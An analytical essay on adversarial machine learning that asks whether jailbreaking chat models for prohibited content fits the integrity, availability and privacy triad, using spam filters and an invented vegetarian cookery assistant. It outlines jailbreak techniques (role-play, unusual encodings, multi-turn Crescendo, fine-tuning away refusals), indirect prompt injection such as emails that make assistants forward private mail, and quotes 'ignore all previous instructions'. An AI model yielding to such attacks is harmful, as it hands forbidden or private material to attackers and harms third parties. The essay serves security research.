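# Eliciting prohibited content from language models as an attacker goal beyond integrity, availability and privacy

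## What do integrity, availability and privacy mean for a machine learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. One way researchers classify attacks is by the attacker's goal, and for a long time they recognised three. An attacker could violate a system's integrity by making it give wrong results that suit the attacker, break down its availability so that other people can no longer rely on it, or compromise its privacy by getting restricted information out of it. This triad closely resembles the confidentiality, integrity and availability that general computer security has long tried to protect.

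Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, brought a kind of attack that does not fit easily under integrity, availability or privacy. A developer forbids its model to produce certain material, such as instructions for making a weapon, and someone with an ordinary account finds a wording that gets it anyway. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists such attacks under a separate, fourth goal. Whether a fourth goal is needed depends on what the three older ones mean, and the people who first defined those had spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind.

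### One spam filter, three attacks

A learning spam filter starts with messages that somebody has already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in an earlier work also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe one such filter, SpamBayes, which splits each message into tokens (roughly, words) and scores each token by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. To classify a new message, it combines the token scores, treating words as independent of one another, and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure. Filters of this type periodically retrain on new mail to stay up to date, so anyone who can send an email may have some influence on what the filter learns.

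A spammer can try to get past a filter by misspelling the words that give a message away, or by padding it with words that are common in ordinary correspondence. If this works, the spammer has violated the filter's integrity. The filter has produced a false negative, meaning that it has labelled something harmful as harmless, but it still handles everyone else's mail as before. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that an obfuscated sales pitch may sell less. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), spammers began to put their text into attached images in 2005. Filter makers responded with tools that extract text from images, and spammers then covered the images with noise, much like the distorted characters that websites use to keep spam bots out.

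The spammer can also influence the filter during training. Barreno and colleagues give the example of the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish it from "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the spammer sends the harmless version first and the filter learns it as legitimate mail, the pitch has a good chance of getting through later.

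An attack on availability makes a spam filter block legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues built one for SpamBayes, called a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary, in the simplest case every word of the victim's language. When the filter learns these messages as spam, the spam score of every word in them rises, and legitimate messages start to look suspicious. The researchers used a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, with attack messages making up at most a tenth of the training data. They report that a small share was enough to make the attack highly effective. A variant, the focused attack, blocks one particular message whose wording the attacker can partly guess. An attacker may want to get advertisements through, since a user whose filter blocks legitimate mail may well turn it off. A dishonest merchant might instead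 want to stop a competitor from receiving orders.

A privacy attack on the filter could expose people's mail, because that mail is its training data. Huang and colleagues describe the threat in general terms and do not demonstrate it on a spam filter, but it applies easily to one. Their most powerful attacker already knows every training record except one. The attacker lists the possible values of the missing record, simulates how the system would respond in each case, then queries the real system and picks the value whose simulated responses are closest to the real ones. For a mail filter, the missing record would be someone's private email. The filter could still label every message correctly during the attack.

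The defence they favour is differential privacy, which adds randomness to what the system gives out. Take two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ in a single row, and a randomised mechanism M that answers queries about them. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every possible response t,

log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε.

When ε is small, changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any response, so an attacker who knows all the other records still cannot tell which candidate record is the true one without an impractical number of queries. However, the noise also makes the system's answers less useful.

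### How the definitions developed

The scheme began with two goals, integrity and availability. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system, how specific the target is, and which of these two kinds of security violation results. Its running example was an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. An integrity attack "results in intrusion points being classified as normal", and an availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes "effectively unusable". The paper mentioned in passing that an attacker might make a learner report information about its internal state, but gave that no category.

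They also used "attack" to mean an action against the learning system, and "intrusion" to mean an action against the computers that the system guards. So an integrity attack on a detector normally damages whatever the detector protects rather than the detector itself.

In their 2010 article Barreno and colleagues kept the same two violations and tied them to assets, the things a defender wants to protect. The integrity goal is "to prevent attackers from reaching system assets", and the availability goal is to prevent them from interfering with normal operation. They also put the contest into mathematical form. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which produces a classifier f from the training data. The attacker chooses a procedure for generating the inputs that f will meet. The outcome is the total cost

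Σ C(x, f(x), y),

where x is an input, f(x) the label that the classifier gives it, y its true label, and C the cost of that combination. In an integrity attack the high costs fall on false negatives. In an availability attack they fall on false positives, the harmless items that the system blocks.

This game makes two assumptions. The first is that every input has a true label, which determines whether the classifier got it wrong. The second, made to simplify the exposition, is that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though according to the paper the argument extends to other cost functions. Both assumptions fit spam fairly well, because a message either is an unwanted advertisement or isn't, and the person who owns the inbox is the one who suffers.

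In 2011, Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier versions of the taxonomy, added privacy as a third violation, in which the adversary obtains information from the learner, "compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". They acknowledge that their original taxonomy, from five years earlier, had not captured such attacks, and they treat them separately because they find them qualitatively different from integrity and availability violations. The triad in machine learning is therefore itself the result of extending a taxonomy to cover attacks it had left out.

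*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applies confidentiality, integrity and availability, the categories of general computer security, to machine learning systems. Attacks on confidentiality expose either the model, whose structure and parameters may be valuable intellectual property, or its training data. Exposing the data raises privacy concerns because the records may belong to patients or other people who have an interest in keeping them secret. Attacks on availability try to prevent access to meaningful outputs or to features of the system. Integrity attacks are those that "induce particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing". This definition is much broader than the one from 2006 and does not mention detectors or false negatives. The paper leaves the effects of machine learning on safety in society out of scope.

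A year later Biggio and Roli returned to wording closer to the original, which they say their framework builds on. Their attacker violates integrity in order "to evade detection without compromising normal system operation", violates availability to compromise the functions that legitimate users depend on, and violates privacy to obtain private information about the system, its users or its data. They also trace evasion research to spam filters, particularly to 2004 work showing that a few well-chosen changes to a message could trick a linear classifier without making the message much harder to read.

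By 2017, therefore, an attack on "integrity" could mean, narrowly, getting something past a detector or, broadly, getting the output the attacker wants. The difference hardly matters for a spam filter, because the output the spammer wants is the wrong label. It matters more for a system that writes text, and how far a jailbreak counts as filter evasion depends partly on which sense is used.

Vassilev and colleagues give NIST's definitions for predictive AI, its term for systems that classify or forecast. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that forces a system both "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective. An availability breakdown disrupts the ability of "other users or processes" to get timely and reliable access, so a person who spoils only their own session would not cause one. A privacy compromise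 is the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, including details of the training data, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or the architecture.

They also explain why they write "privacy" where a computer security textbook would have "confidentiality". Researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both theft of information about the model and outputs that expose its training data. The reason is more custom than principle, and the two need different protection. Differential privacy, for example, protects training data against reconstruction but gives no guarantee against an attacker who sends queries in order to copy the model.

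### How a chat model comes to refuse

A spam filter blocks things because blocking is its job. A chat model has to acquire its refusals, and it acquires them in stages.

For pre-training, the developer collects a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and trains the model to predict the next token. To predict well, the model has to learn much of what the text contains, and the training procedure does not distinguish harmful content, such as a recipe for a poison, from harmless content, such as a chemistry lesson. The model therefore ends up, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, with a variety of capabilities and tendencies, including some the developer does not want.

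Refusal training comes afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the usual steps with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer adjusts the chat model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards. If the ideal answers and the comparisons favour declining certain requests, the model becomes more likely to decline them, even in wordings that did not appear in training.

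Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions placed before the user's text. It describes what the application is for and how the model should behave. Many deployers also add filters, which are separate classifiers, often language models themselves, that check inputs or outputs and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. These filters descend fairly directly from the spam filter, and attackers can fool them too. They may also fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

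Safeguards are technical restrictions on a model's use, such as refusal training, system prompts and filters. The text they are meant to block is called policy-violating content. Each developer or deployer writes its own rules, so what counts as a violation varies.

None of these safeguards deletes what the model learned in pre-training. Refusal training makes some outputs less likely, and an attacker can try to make them likely again. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make the model "unlearn" it later. But removing data may hurt the model's ability to generalise and to recognise harmful content, and researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned information. The system prompt is vulnerable because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so no firm barrier separates the deployer's rules from what the user types.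 Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into a form field. In March 2025 they concluded that models of the time remained highly vulnerable to hostile prompts, despite a growing number of proposed defences.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is input from a model's own user that is meant to get past the safeguards on the model's output. Some jailbreaks set one learned tendency against another, typically following instructions or playing a role against declining requests. Others put a request into a form that refusal training did not cover but that the model can still process, such as an unusual encoding or a less common language. Attackers can also search for effective inputs automatically, sometimes by having one language model write attempts against another while a third model judges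 the results. Attacks that succeed on a model with public weights sometimes work on closed models as well.

The same user may type hostile prompts for other reasons. Tricking a chatbot into revealing its system prompt compromises privacy. If the user manipulates an agent, a language model that can use tools, into running the attacker's commands on the company's database, the attack violates integrity. A prompt is a jailbreak when the user wants output that the safeguards forbid.

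In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model processes while working for someone else, so the attacker never needs to interact with the model directly. The planted text might make a search assistant summarize its sources falsely, which violates integrity. It might also make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, which violates privacy, or start a task so slow that the service becomes useless, which violates availability. Researchers have described a version that spreads by itself, in which an injected email instructs the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. These attacks fit the triad fairly easily because, as with the spam filter, a stranger interferes with a system that someone else relies on.

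People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The confusion is understandable because the techniques overlap. Planted text can use a jailbreak to override the system prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the methods of indirect injection. But they still distinguish the two by who the attacker is. An indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the model's primary user, whereas in a jailbreak the primary user is the attacker and, if it works, gets the answer they asked for.

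## Why does a request for prohibited text fit the three goals poorly?

A jailbreak only partly resembles a spammer's trick. In both cases, someone disguises an input so that a safeguard fails to stop it. But a spammer who misspells a few words in an advertisement for pills wants the advertisement to reach people's inboxes, while someone who wraps a request in a role-play may want a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

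| | Spam evasion | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker submits | The harmful message itself, in disguise | A request for harmful material, in disguise |
| What the system should do | Label the message as spam | Decline, or give only a harmless answer |
| What makes the result an error | The label does not match the message | The answer breaks the developer's rules |
| What the attacker gains | A chance to sell to whoever reads the message | The answer |
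| Where the damage occurs | In the inbox that the filter guards | Usually outside the system, and often later |

### A disguised message and a disguised request

A spammer can disguise a message to get past a filter, but people must still be able to read it for the advertisement to work. Biggio and Roli describe the same constraint on malware, which must still work after the attacker alters it to look harmless. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot has more freedom because the prompt is only a way to get the answer. It can be long, strange or even gibberish as long as the model responds.

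Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar comparison with attacks on image classifiers. Researchers usually allow those attackers only tiny changes, such as shifting each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would prove nothing. Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit for jailbreaks, since the harmful output should never appear, whatever the input. They call an attack trivial if it asks the model to repeat a harmful text that the user has just typed in. This is the closest a chatbot user comes to sending spam, because the harmful material goes in with the input and comes out unchanged, whereas a jailbreak is worth attempting when the model adds something the user did not already have.

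A spam filter that lets spam through has failed at its one task. A chatbot's main task is to answer people, and a jailbroken chatbot may still do that well, understanding the request, following it and writing a clear and accurate reply. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks lowered accuracy on science questions by an average of about a third for the weakest Claude model tested, but by only 7.7% for the strongest.

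If the answer is accurate, it is less obvious what the error consists of. In the spam game, the cost C(x, f(x), y) depends on y, the true label of the input. Barreno and colleagues assume that the defender can find out y somehow, perhaps by having people sort the messages or by observing what an input does to a test system. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts jailbreaking in a different form. The attacker starts from a plain request that the model would probably refuse, and looks for a prompt P such that

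JB(LLM(P)) = 1.

Here LLM(P) is the model's response, and JB is a function that returns 1 if the response is objectionable and 0 if it isn't. The formula has no y because JB evaluates the response on its own, without comparing it with a correct answer.

A jailbreak could be treated as a kind of misclassification, with "objectionable" as the true label of the response, but somebody would have to decide what is objectionable. That decision is difficult and often subjective, so the formal treatment assumes that JB exists. Spam is also partly subjective, but recipients can decide what counts as spam in their own inboxes. The recipient of a jailbroken answer is the attacker, who does not object to it. The answer is at fault because it breaks a rule, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) accordingly describes a jailbreak as making the model disregard policy constraints.

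In a jailbreak, the attacker's gain is also separate from the damage. A spammer earns nothing until a stranger reads the message and pays, and the filter protects that stranger's inbox. A jailbreaker has what they wanted as soon as the answer appears, and the developer's data and computers are unchanged. If the user poisons someone, it will happen elsewhere, perhaps months later, to a person who may never have used the chatbot.

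### Nobody else loses access

Availability is the easiest of the three goals to rule out. An availability breakdown deprives other people of a service. A jailbreak widens the attacker's own access to what the model can do, while everyone else's chats continue as usual.

This gap in the triad predates chatbots. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) reviewed earlier schemes that sorted attacks by their results. One scheme used the headings corruption, leakage and denial, which roughly match integrity, confidentiality and availability. Howard and Longstaff accepted that many individual attacks belong under exactly one of these headings, but they made exceptions for intruders who only want to increase their access to a computer or network and for those who use its resources without degrading the service for others.

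A jailbreak is more like increased access than theft of resources. The user normally has a valid account, and a forbidden answer need not take more computing time than a permitted one. The user gains a capability that the developer had denied them, though it is harder to say whether that makes the jailbreak a breach of access control.

Prompts can attack availability. Vassilev and colleagues include direct prompting among the ways to do so, for instance with inputs that increase the computation a model has to perform. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) lists "denial of service", in which the model produces little or no text, as one possible intent of a jailbreak. Its example is a prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and not reply. A user who types this into their own chat only stops their own assistant from replying. An outsider who plants it in a document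 might stop someone else's, which would be an indirect prompt injection against availability. Both want less output from the model, unlike a person seeking prohibited text, who wants more.

Jailbreaks can make a chatbot less available to legitimate users, but only as a side effect. If a developer tightens its filters in response to jailbreaks, the chatbot may stop answering a nurse's legitimate questions about overdoses. The jailbreaker gains nothing from this false positive. Availability attacks on spam filters produce the same kind of error, but there the attacker intends it, as in a dictionary attack meant to block legitimate mail.

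### Dangerous information and abusive material

Developers prohibit content for different reasons, and the reason affects how the content fails to fit the triad. Dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, is harmful because of what the reader learns. With abusive material, such as harassing messages and sexual images of real people, the harm lies in making or sending the text or image itself. One answer can contain both, such as a guide to writing fraudulent emails (dangerous information) along with a finished email designed to cheat a particular pensioner (abusive material).

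Dangerous information has to be correct to be useful. A bomb recipe that does not work gives no uplift, meaning that it does not help a person achieve more than they could by other available means. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise have trouble judging whether bomb instructions would yield a useful design, so the attacker may not know whether the attack has worked. "Integrity violation" is an awkward name for this attack because the attacker needs a correct answer. The developer wants the model to refuse, but if it does answer, the developer should hope that the answer is wrong, since a model that performs better in the ordinary sense is more dangerous here.

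Privacy seems a closer fit, because the model gives someone information that the developer did not want them to have. But a privacy compromise exposes confidential information that the system holds, and a jailbreak need not do that. A model can put together a poison recipe from textbooks and public articles without revealing a secret. The attack would also compromise privacy if the developer had trained the model on a classified manual and the prompt brought out a page of it.

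Abusive material hardly resembles a leak. The user may already know everything in a threatening message, including the victim's name and address. A fabricated sexual image violates someone's privacy in the everyday sense, but it need not reveal anything the system held about them, because the user may have supplied the photograph and the model invented the rest. Accuracy also matters much less for abusive material, since an insult can hurt without being true and a fabricated image can do harm because it is false.

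That leaves integrity as the nearest fit for abusive material, but integrity needs some standard by which the output is wrong, and the words alone often do not provide one. The same threat could appear in a crime novel or in an email to a former partner, and the model may have no information about which the user intends. Rando and colleagues' premise that harmful output should never occur fits a working nerve agent recipe better than a threat, because a threat is harmful only in some uses. Sexual images of real people differ from threats because making one without the person's consent wrongs them even if the user never shows it to anyone.

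### What a burglar wants the money for

Someone who thinks the triad is sufficient can reply that this argument confuses the violation with the attacker's reasons for it. A burglary is the same kind of break-in whether the burglar wants money for rent or for gambling. On this view, a taxonomy of security violations classifies what happens to the system, so an attacker's plans for weapons or harassment give no reason to add a fourth goal.

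Much work in computer security supports separating the security goal an attack violates from the attacker's motive. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019) describes attackers who disable a camera feed to hide what they are doing, delete stored footage to remove evidence, or install ransomware to earn money, and it lists all three attacks as violations of availability. Barreno and colleagues discuss the defender's security goals separately from the attacker's incentives. A dishonest merchant who blocks a competitor's orders violates availability, and the motive is to make the competitor lose sales. According to Applegate and Stavrou, John Howard's 1997 study of 4,299 internet security incidents classified attackers, results and objectives separately.

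Some of the trouble comes from the word "goal", which can mean either the property an attacker violates or the attacker's final purpose. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* distinguishes what the attacker intends from the effect the prompt has, but uses the same labels for both. Vassilev and colleagues define attackers' goals by the system properties they seek to violate, so their scheme is at least meant to leave out final purposes. They also decline to divide misuse into kinds, because attackers often use the same techniques to get around restrictions on very different kinds of misuse.

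The reply does defeat one argument for a fourth goal, that a nerve agent is much worse than an unwanted advertisement. That is a difference in severity, which the triad was never meant to measure. But the reply also assumes that one can describe the break-in without mentioning its purpose. This is easy with a burglary, where somebody has forced a window and taken someone else's money.

Requests for dangerous information are harder to fit into the three goals. If we leave out the weapon that the user hopes to build, a person with a valid account received an accurate answer from a working service, and no private data was exposed. The only thing wrong is that the developer had forbidden the answer and trained the model not to give it. This is not an ordinary breach of integrity, availability or privacy, so someone who wants to keep the triad still has to say which property the user violated.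 They might argue that refusing was part of the model's intended behaviour, which would make the jailbreak an integrity violation, or that the forbidden answer was a restricted resource, which would bring the jailbreak closer to a breach of confidentiality.

For threats and harassment, the burglar comparison gives a sensible result up to a point. If a novelist and a stalker use the same jailbreak and receive the same threatening letter, the same thing has happened to the system, so a taxonomy of violations should treat the two cases alike. The novelist then counts as an attacker. The same gap as before also remains, because both of them got past a restriction on output.

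The comparison with burglary works less well for sexual images of real people. A burglar takes the money first and spends it afterwards, so the break-in is easy to separate from its purpose. But a user who makes a non-consensual image may want nothing more than to make it, and doing so is already a wrong, whatever the user plans to do with the image. The person harmed may neither own nor use the system, and none of the three goals refers to them.

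The reply leaves room for adding a property to the list. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) mentions that critics had already called the confidentiality, integrity and availability triad incomplete, and cites a proposal with eight properties. The additions include accountability, authenticity and non-repudiation, which stops a person from credibly denying an action such as sending a message. None of the eight plainly covers a system that gives its own user a forbidden answer. A property that did would have to concern the restriction the user got past and apply equally to the novelist and the stalker.

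## Can a jailbreak count as an integrity attack on the developer's intended behaviour?

A jailbreak might already count as an integrity attack if the developer wanted the model to refuse. People can mean two things by this. They may mean that the safeguard failed as a filter and wrongly let a request through, much as a spam filter lets through an advertisement. Or they may mean that the model gave an answer the developer does not permit, regardless of what happened inside the system.

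A harmless, invented example can distinguish eliciting prohibited content from an integrity attack. A vegetarian cookery site runs a chat assistant on a general-purpose language model. The site forbids the assistant from giving recipes with meat or fish, although the model learned many in pre-training. A visitor wants a recipe for beef stew.

### The safeguard as a filter

Let y(x) be 1 if the request x asks for a recipe with meat or fish, and 0 if it doesn't. Let g(x) be 1 if the safeguard makes the assistant decline, and 0 if it doesn't. When a visitor asks "How do I make beef stew?", y(x) and g(x) are both 1, and the assistant refuses. The visitor then asks for a short story in which a butcher's widow teaches her grandson the family stew, with exact quantities. If g(x) is now 0 while y(x) is still 1, the safeguard has produced a false negative, the same error that a spammer tries to cause.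 Here y(x) provides the true label that the jailbreak formula lacked, but it labels the request rather than the answer.

This description is accurate if the site runs a separate input filter, since the filter was trained to sort requests and has sorted one wrongly. It fits the whole system less well, because the label on a request does not determine what the model will write. Someone might innocently ask for a hearty winter pie and receive a recipe for steak and kidney, which breaks the site's rule even though the filter made no mistake. Or the filter might produce a false negative by missing the request for a story about the widow, but the visitor gains nothing if the model writes one in which she cooks with mushrooms.

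An attack can also be spread over a conversation. Vassilev and colleagues describe Crescendo, which starts with prompts that seem harmless and adapts over several turns until the model produces what the attacker wants. On the cookery site, a visitor could begin with slow cooking in general and move towards the stew one question at a time. A filter might label every message correctly and still fail to prevent the result. If it labelled the whole conversation instead, it would have to judge the assistant's earlier answers as well as the visitor's requests.

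A verdict of 0 or 1 also cannot represent partial answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in its rules for model behaviour to "safe completion" in September 2025, hoping for more helpful and transparent responses near safety boundaries. A cookery assistant that worked this way might explain how to braise and then suggest mushrooms, neither blocking the visitor's request nor granting it.

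### A set of permitted answers

In the second version, x is everything the model receives, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. For each x there is a set P(x) of outputs that the developer permits. Let f(x) be the model's actual output and T the set of outputs that the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds an x for which

f(x) ∈ T and f(x) ∉ P(x).

On the cookery site, T contains all usable recipes for beef stew. P(x) contains every reply without a meat or fish recipe, such as a lentil stew recipe, a refusal or a joke about cows. If the widow's story includes the real recipe, it is in T and outside P(x), so the visitor has violated the system's integrity. The mushroom version is in P(x), so it is not a violation. The steak and kidney pie recipe is outside P(x), but the person who got it only wanted a pie, so this is a malfunction, not an attack. Crescendo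 needs no special treatment because x already includes the earlier turns.

The set has to depend on x because the same words can be acceptable in reply to one input but not another. The blogger thezvi summarises an example in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI restricted hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but allowed the model to transform such material if the user had supplied it. It prohibited sexual content involving minors even as a transformation of user-supplied material. A test based only on the output could not express the difference between these rules. The cookery site would face a similar choice if a visitor pasted in a beef stew recipe and asked for metric units.

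A user's wishes can also change what is permissible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks the model to insult them for fun. The model should generally do so, despite a default policy against abuse. However, a request for help making a bomb does not override the safety rule. Constructing P(x) therefore requires knowing which rules a user can set aside.

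The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by level of authority. The levels in the October 2025 edition are root, system, developer, user and guideline (OpenAI, 2025). Users can override guidelines but not root rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. A developer who builds an application on the model can add instructions that its users cannot lift, such as the cookery site's ban on meat. A visitor who writes "ignore all previous instructions" changes x but not the set of permitted answers. The jailbreaker is trying to get an output that would be permitted only if the user had the authority to change the rule.

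The formula doesn't show that the same x can produce different outputs, because chat models usually choose their words with some randomness. Suppose a plain request for beef stew has a 1% chance of getting a recipe on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A visitor who sends it a hundred times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one recipe, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Although the visitor hasn't disguised the request, it still makes sense to count the recipe as a violation, because the site forbade that output and the visitor was trying to get it.

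### NIST's definition for generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues barely change their definition of an integrity violation when they apply it to generative AI. The attacker still forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives", but now the system produces output, rather than predictions, that serves the attacker's objective. The two parts of this definition match those of the formula. An output outside P(x) fails the intended objectives, if those include the site's rule, and an output in T is what the attacker wanted. As written, the definition covers the widow's stew and jailbreaks in general.

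Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an integrity attack does not require anyone to be deceived. They do follow it with the remark that people and businesses rely on these systems for research and other work, so attackers can turn that trust against them. A user who elicits a recipe and follows it does not exploit anyone's trust in this way. But the remark describes a possible consequence of integrity violations and adds no condition to the definition. The definition of availability, by contrast, explicitly mentions other users. NIST's taxonomy also already includes a case in which a system's own user violates integrity, by manipulating an agent into running commands on a company's database.

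NIST classifies jailbreaking as an integrity attack when an outsider plants the jailbreak through indirect prompt injection. If the user types the jailbreak to get forbidden output, Vassilev and colleagues assign it to the separate goal of misuse. Calling the outsider's attack a jailbreak is slightly awkward, because their glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. The same failure can also go under two headings. For example, an outsider might hide text in a web page that makes the cookery assistant recommend beef stew to an unsuspecting vegetarian, and a visitor might obtain the identical recipe on purpose. In both cases the output f(x) is outside P(x), but only in the second did the user want it.

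Other classifications come close to treating jailbreaks as integrity attacks. Wang and Luan group jailbreaks with data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, as attacks in which data compromises a model, and say that a jailbroken model carries out "unintended behaviors". That is nearly the language of integrity, but they classify attacks by the direction of damage between data and model. Papernot and colleagues' 2016 definition, which concerns outputs of the attacker's choosing, would easily cover jailbreaks on its own. However, they were writing mainly about classifiers, and elsewhere they describe the outputs of an integrity attack as incorrect.

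### What the developer intended

Applying the P(x) version requires specifying the system's intended behaviour. This could be found in the published rules, the behaviour the developer trained into the model, or the purpose a deployer uses it for.

A few developers now publish detailed rules that can help establish what behaviour they intend. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI says its Model Spec "outlines the intended behavior" of the models in its products, which is very close to NIST's phrase. OpenAI also says that the public version may leave out some details and that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

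OpenAI attributes this gap partly to how it writes the rules. The rules usually describe behaviour the company hopes to reach within three months, so training can lag behind them. Training may also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it cannot cover every situation users will create. A model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to give wrong ones elsewhere.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap on 596 short conversations that test 225 points in the rules. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking, the best of the six models they report, in 89%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, reached 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance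 or by how often such cases arise. Even so, the prompts were simple, everyday ones with no attempt to trick the model, and the models still produced outputs outside P(x) fairly often. Anyone who uses published rules as the standard of integrity therefore also needs the second half of the formula, the attacker's target, to avoid counting many ordinary mistakes as attacks.

Trained behaviour is a poor standard on its own, because the answer that a jailbreak elicits also comes from the trained model, so the comparison is between f(x) and itself. Another possible standard is what the model usually does. If the cookery assistant refuses 99 out of 100 plain requests for beef stew, a prompt that reliably gets the recipe has produced something abnormal. But any fault in training would then become part of the intended behaviour once it was common enough. OpenAI, by contrast, says it treats behaviour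 that training has inadvertently made inconsistent with the Model Spec as a serious bug.

The deployer's purpose can differ from both the published rules and the trained behaviour. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test conversations, a developer has told HaikuBot to respond with a single haiku, no matter what. A user writing to a romantic partner asks for three to choose from, and the grading instructions accept only a single haiku. Suppose that HaikuBot belongs to a greeting card shop, whose owner wrote the rule only to keep the bot from chatting and would gladly offer three haiku. Suppose also that the trained model tends to give one haiku followed by a friendly sentence. The published rules, the owner's purpose and the trained behaviour then lead to three different replies. If the user keeps pressing until the bot writes three haiku, the user has violated the rule as written but got a reply that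 the owner would be happy to give.

The most workable standard is probably the rules the developer and deployer have set, interpreted according to their purpose where the wording is unclear. OpenAI asks its models to respect both the letter and the implied intent of higher-level instructions. This does not settle the HaikuBot case, since only the shop's owner can say whether three haiku are acceptable. Most of the jailbreaks that worry people are less ambiguous. For example, a developer's published rules forbid help with biological weapons, the model normally refuses to give it, and few, if any, legitimate deployers would want it to do otherwise.

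OpenAI's Model Spec provides some evidence against treating a jailbreak as an integrity attack. It divides the risks from models into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. Misaligned goals include obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website, and execution errors include giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Harmful instructions are a separate group because the harm comes from doing what the user or developer asked. People who write rules for models may therefore see a user who wants something harmful as a different problem from a system that goes wrong. A jailbreak nevertheless combines the two, because the user gives a harmful instruction and the model breaks the rule that should have made it decline.

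### How refusal fails

Refusal training does not delete what a model learned earlier, so refusing is a fairly separate behaviour added to abilities the model still has. The ways this behaviour fails are relevant to both versions.

The clearest example is what Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. Someone who can change a model's parameters, because the developer has released them or lets customers fine-tune the model, trains it further until it stops refusing. This training is meant to remove the refusals rather than teach the model the forbidden subject from scratch.

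A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Some attacks, written by hand or found by automated search, exploit this by trying to make the response start with agreement, which makes it more likely to continue in the same way. Such attacks suggest that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a response, though they do not rule out that something later in the response could stop it. The strongest Claude model that Zhu and colleagues tested also kept most of its accuracy when jailbroken, as one would expect if refusing is separate from ability.

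Whether a jailbreak is comparable to evading a spam filter depends largely on why it works. A request in an unusual encoding, which Vassilev and colleagues class as mismatched generalization, closely resembles a spammer's misspelling, and "false negative" is a reasonable name for the result. A role-play that sets another learned tendency against refusing belongs to their other type, competing objectives. The model can comply with it without mistaking a forbidden request for a permitted one. The spam filter had no second task that could outweigh the first, so the comparison doesn't fit this type.

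The P(x) version handles both types because it depends only on the output, but this also makes it less informative. An engineer who knows that f(x) fell outside P(x) still does not know whether to train the model on more kinds of input or to make it give more weight to refusing.

An attack can violate integrity even if, like a jailbreak, it leaves the model unchanged. The user of the cookery site has altered no weights, and the next visitor will talk to the same assistant. Researchers in adversarial machine learning accepted this use of "integrity" long before chatbots. Papernot and colleagues note that attacks on a finished model do not tamper with it, but they still classify those that make it produce chosen wrong outputs as integrity attacks. In their view, the attacker undermines the integrity of the inference process, by which the model gets from an input to an output.

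### The same recipe without a violation

A general cookery site could run the same model without the ban on meat. Its visitors could ask for the beef stew and get it, perhaps with the same prompt the jailbreaker used, and nobody would have violated anything. A critic can argue that a dangerous text is equally dangerous whichever site it came from, so a lapse in integrity cannot be what is wrong with it.

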